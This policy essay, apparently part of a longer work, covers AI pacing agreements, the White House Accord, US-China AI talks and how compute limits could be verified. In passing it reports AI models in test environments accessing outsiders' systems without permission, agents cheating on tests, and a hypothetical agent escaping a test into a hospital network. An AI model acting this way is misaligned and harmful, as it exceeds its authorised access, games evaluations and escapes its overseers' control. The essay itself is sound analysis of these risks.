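In 1969 the Justice Department sued the largest American carmakers, accusing them of conspiring to delay equipment that reduced pollution. The companies had presented their arrangement as cooperation on research, and they settled the case that year. The carmakers were accused of delaying a technology that protected people, whereas AI developers who agreed to hold back a model would be doing so because it is dangerous. But a better model can also protect people, for example by finding security flaws, so officials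 would have reason to look closely at any promise to hold one back.

Competition law still lets a company slow down on its own, and it lets competitors lobby the government together, which is one advantage of a petition to Washington over a private pact. Competitors can usually also share incident reports and agree on how to test a model, provided that they don't use the meetings to divide up customers or shut out rivals. The line between allowed and illegal cooperation is not always clear. If every developer adopted a test that took three months, releases would come later even though nobody had agreed on a date. A small open-weight developer that could not afford the test might then complain that the standard was meant to shut it out.

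Congress could settle the matter by passing an exemption from competition law. The Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, is another possible route, because it gives companies a defence against competition claims when they carry out a voluntary agreement sponsored by the government. Officials would have to follow the Act's procedures. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not excuse price-fixing by showing that government employees had known of it and tacitly approved.

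### The White House Accord

President Trump has supported the companies but has not given them an exemption. On 29 September 2026, he and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, not only AI far beyond human ability. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia.

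Each company agreed to set up four layers of control:

1. Controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including risks from hacking and from biological and chemical weapons.
2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether staff have fixed any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company.
4. An independent committee of the board, which receives reports from everyone else.

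The arrangement resembles the way large companies audit their accounts. It is meant to ensure that people other than a model's developers also judge whether it is safe. The companies also promised that their models would not break into other systems. By then, Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models in test environments accessed outsiders' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed incidents.

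The accord creates no new legal requirements and doesn't oblige anyone to slow down. A company that dismissed its auditor would mainly risk embarrassment. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Basu reports that Amodei described it as only "a start", while David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. The signatories did agree to meet regularly to develop standards, and left open the possibility of turning the measures into law.

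On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began to hack outside systems. If so, people at OpenAI could see the danger, but too few of them had the power to act on it. A board committee might help if its members are willing to overrule the chief executive. Outside auditors could determine within about a year whether the companies have built the four layers, but the public will learn this only if someone publishes the findings.

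### American and Chinese talks since 2024

Officials from the United States and China held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on technology. The meeting produced no joint statement, and no second round followed before President Biden left office. But in November 2024, Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country can inspect the other's nuclear command system, so neither can check this promise, though both have obvious reasons to keep it.

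In May 2026 Trump visited Beijing, and the two governments agreed to open a new dialogue on AI. Chips received at least as much attention as safety. According to Fudan University, Jensen Huang was not on the White House's first list of business leaders but boarded the president's plane during a stop in Alaska, which set off speculation about Nvidia's sales to China.

Expectations for the dialogue were modest. Before the September round, Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, thought the two sides would try to agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that the officials discussed AI during wider trade consultations. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then said that he and Vice-Premier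 He Lifeng had agreed on an emergency hotline. Yicai's *中美是否同意建立关于AI安全的紧急联络热线* (2026) reported that on 24 September a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, would not confirm the hotline and told a reporter to ask the department responsible.

At the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, both governments confirmed that they would hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another exchange in November ("by" November in the American version), and set up a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House's fact sheet and the account from China's State Council. The two texts are almost the same, but the White House used the term "super intelligence" throughout where the State Council used "AI". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said that both leaders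 had agreed on Trump's term. 羊城派's *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry would say only that it respected the American wording.

Unlike the trivial disagreement over the name, a disagreement over the word "incident" could make the channel useless. Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes from a test and spreads to a hospital network in Shanghai. Chinese officials might take it for an attack by the American government. American officials could quickly tell them that it was an accident and explain how to recognise the agent and shut it down. To do so, they would have to learn of the escape from the company, decide that it was serious enough to report and know whom to call. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on 17 November that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or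 what would happen after an alert.

Governments also have reasons to stay silent, since a warning may reveal what a secret model can do or which weakness it exploited. A government may also refuse to answer a hotline. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, although the two armed forces had agreed on ways to communicate in a crisis. The AI channel probably has a better chance of working when both governments want to contain an accident than when they blame each other for it.

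In a speech on 10 November, ahead of another planned meeting between the two presidents in Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the countries next to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of them. The aim was partly to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", as quoted in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). When Trump agreed to the alert system in September, he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to the same report. The dialogue contains no commitment to slow development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

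Caixin's *中美达成八点成果共识 同意建立人工智能事件的沟通渠道* (2026) lists the AI agreement as one of eight results of the September visit. Others concerned trade, and Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) describes the AI agreement alongside tariff cuts and Chinese purchases of American coal. Trade officials meet often, so AI gets regular attention, but a dispute over tariffs could now interrupt the safety talks too.

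### Declarations that bind nobody

Countries agree most readily on declarations that commit them to little. In February 2026, 86 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration in New Delhi calling for secure and trustworthy AI. The United States had refused to sign the declaration at the previous summit, in Paris a year earlier. But Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported that the New Delhi declaration contained no concrete commitments, only voluntary projects such as pooling research capacity.

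The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, of 9 November 2026, is more specific and has far fewer signatories. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026) reported that six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, had signed. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to have outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Google and Meta had accepted outside audits at the White House six weeks earlier, so objections to audits are unlikely to explain why they didn't sign.

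Without the two leading AI countries, the Paris Call cannot control how fast frontier AI development moves. It could still help somewhat if the companies that signed it start alerting governments that would otherwise receive no warning. France and Canada are more likely to get a warning from OpenAI under this arrangement than under a channel between Washington and Beijing.

### What each side might trade

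Diplomats and researchers disagree about how much the United States should seek from China, and what it should offer in return.

The narrowest approach covers only dangers that both governments fear, such as terrorists with biological weapons or an AI agent that escapes by accident. The two sides can keep competing, and neither has to reveal its best model or give up any chips. The incident channel is an agreement of this kind. At a press conference on 28 September, a foreign reporter suggested that the channel followed American thinking more than Chinese, since Beijing had argued for broader rules on ethics and human control. Guo Jiakun avoided the comparison and repeated that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, according to *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. China has therefore accepted a narrow agreement while still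 seeking a broader one.

Narrow cooperation does little to reduce the dangers of developing AI quickly. Two governments can promptly warn each other about every accident while their companies build systems that cause more accidents.

In a larger bargain, the United States would relax its export controls on chips, and China would accept tests, inspections or limits on its most capable models. China wants chips badly enough for this to be a serious offer. But China could break its promise after receiving the chips, and the United States could not take them back. The United States could reduce this risk by renting out computing power in data centres outside China instead of selling chips, because a host can end a rental. A new US rule of 19 November restricts such rentals, so American officials could offer to relax it. However, China might not want its AI industry to depend on machines that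 an American official could switch off.

Amodei wants the United States to pursue coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls", so he would not offer chips to China. Anthropic would gain commercially if the controls stayed, whereas Nvidia would gain if they were lifted.

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, has proposed using trade pressure. Washington could increase tariffs or other trade penalties step by step and remove them if China complied, without handing over any sensitive technology. But China can apply pressure too. In April 2025 the United States raised tariffs on Chinese goods to 145%. China responded with tariffs of 125% and restrictions on exports of rare earths, metals that American carmakers and arms manufacturers need. The two sides agreed to a truce in May. Trade pressure would probably work better for a limited demand that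 Beijing could accept without humiliation, such as reporting large training runs, than for a demand to stop competing.

The most ambitious proposal is to stop developing superintelligence altogether. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build superintelligence safely. Amodei considers stopping both infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and the world would lose the benefits. Supporters of a halt think racing is the greater danger, and they accept that a halt would be expensive for the industry and its investors.

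### How governments could verify a limit

Both a halt and a slower pace depend on detecting whether anyone is secretly training a stronger model. The usual proposal is to monitor chips. Countries would declare their large data centres, compare the number of chips inside with manufacturers' sales records, and let inspectors check how the chips are being used. Satellite images and electricity use could help reveal undeclared sites.

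A rough calculation shows why this might work, and why it could become harder. A treaty might forbid training runs above 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in Biden's 2023 order. An Nvidia H100 chip can realistically perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so a run at that threshold would take about 2.9 million days on one chip, or 96 days on 30,000 chips. A data centre with that many chips uses roughly 40 megawatts of electricity and is difficult to hide.

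If better methods cut the compute needed for the same ability by two-thirds each year, then after two years a developer could train an equally capable model in 96 days with about 3,300 chips. The chips would use less than 5 megawatts, about as much as a factory, and the run would fall well below the treaty's threshold. Inspectors would then need to enforce a lower threshold, visit more sites, or have some control over research that reduces the compute needed for training. Controlling research would be much more intrusive than counting chips.

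A halt might be easier to verify than a limit on the rate of progress, even though it is stricter. Inspectors can look for any training run above a fixed size, whereas a limit on the rate requires agreement on how to measure progress, and the earlier estimates of China's lag show how much such measurements depend on the test. But a country that cheated during a halt could gain a larger advantage, because its rivals would have stopped advancing.

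Embedded evaluators could catch some of what chip inspections miss, because they would see how a company used its compute. China is unlikely to let American evaluators into DeepSeek, or the United States to let Chinese ones into OpenAI. Each government might accept evaluators from its own country who used methods the other had approved, but the other government would have to trust that nobody had told those evaluators what to overlook. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent described would be a useful start, because officials cannot compare results until they agree on the tests.

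### Whether China would accept second place

Many people doubt that Beijing would ever sign an agreement that kept it behind. Amodei argued in September that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing the American lead. That argument is well suited to persuading Washington but not Beijing, which would be agreeing to stay behind for longer.

The seriousness of the problem depends on the kind of limit. Suppose China is six months behind, and both countries agree to halve their rate of progress. The gap in ability stays the same, but China now needs a year to reach today's American level. If they instead agree on a ceiling that neither may pass, the United States reaches it first, and China catches up some months later. China therefore has more reason to accept a ceiling, and the United States a speed limit. But a ceiling would guarantee that China does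 not overtake the United States, which has some value to the Americans if they doubt that their lead will last.

Countries have temporarily accepted second place before. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Japan agreed to keep three tons of battleships for every five that Britain and the United States each had. Japan avoided a building race it could not afford, and each country could see roughly what the others were building because battleships are hard to hide. Japan came to resent the ratio, announced in 1934 that it would withdraw, and was free of the limits after 1936. By then the treaty had slowed the competition for more than a decade. An AI agreement that lasted even two or three years might be worth having if researchers used the time well, but the weaker side would need to be able to renegotiate the terms as it caught up.

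The objection is weakest against narrow cooperation. China can report an escaped agent without accepting any ranking, and it has already agreed to make such reports while trying to overtake the United States.

### Whether companies should set their own pace

If developers agreed on how fast to develop AI, they would be deciding how much risk everyone else should bear and how long patients should wait for new drugs. They would also profit, because a slower race would save them billions of dollars on chips and let them charge high prices for each model for longer, much like a cartel. Competition law exists to prevent these dangers, which are reasons to be careful with an exemption even if the safety argument is sincere.

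American politicians outside the administration have begun to argue that the law should decide. On 3 September 2026, the sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI called reports of agents cheating on tests and hacking companies "a warning shot to us all" (New York State Assembly, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, 2026). Representative Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey supported the employees' petition and asked for "clear, mandatory rules of the road" (Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, 2026).

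The companies' defenders can reply that legislators move slowly and know less about the technology than the companies do. Anthropic admitted evaluators within months, without waiting for a law, and what it learns could help Congress write a better one. Such voluntary steps are useful as long as people don't use them to argue against legislation, as Sacks seemed to do with the White House Accord.

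A law would remove some of the obstacles the companies face. If Congress set the limit, developers would not have to agree on it with one another, so they would run much less risk under competition law. They would also know that their American rivals had to obey the same rule. Amodei's November proposals ask for such a law, and Altman has told the White House that development needs pacing. The companies would surely try to influence the limit, but legislators would have to defend their decision in public, and voters could remove them if they got it wrong.
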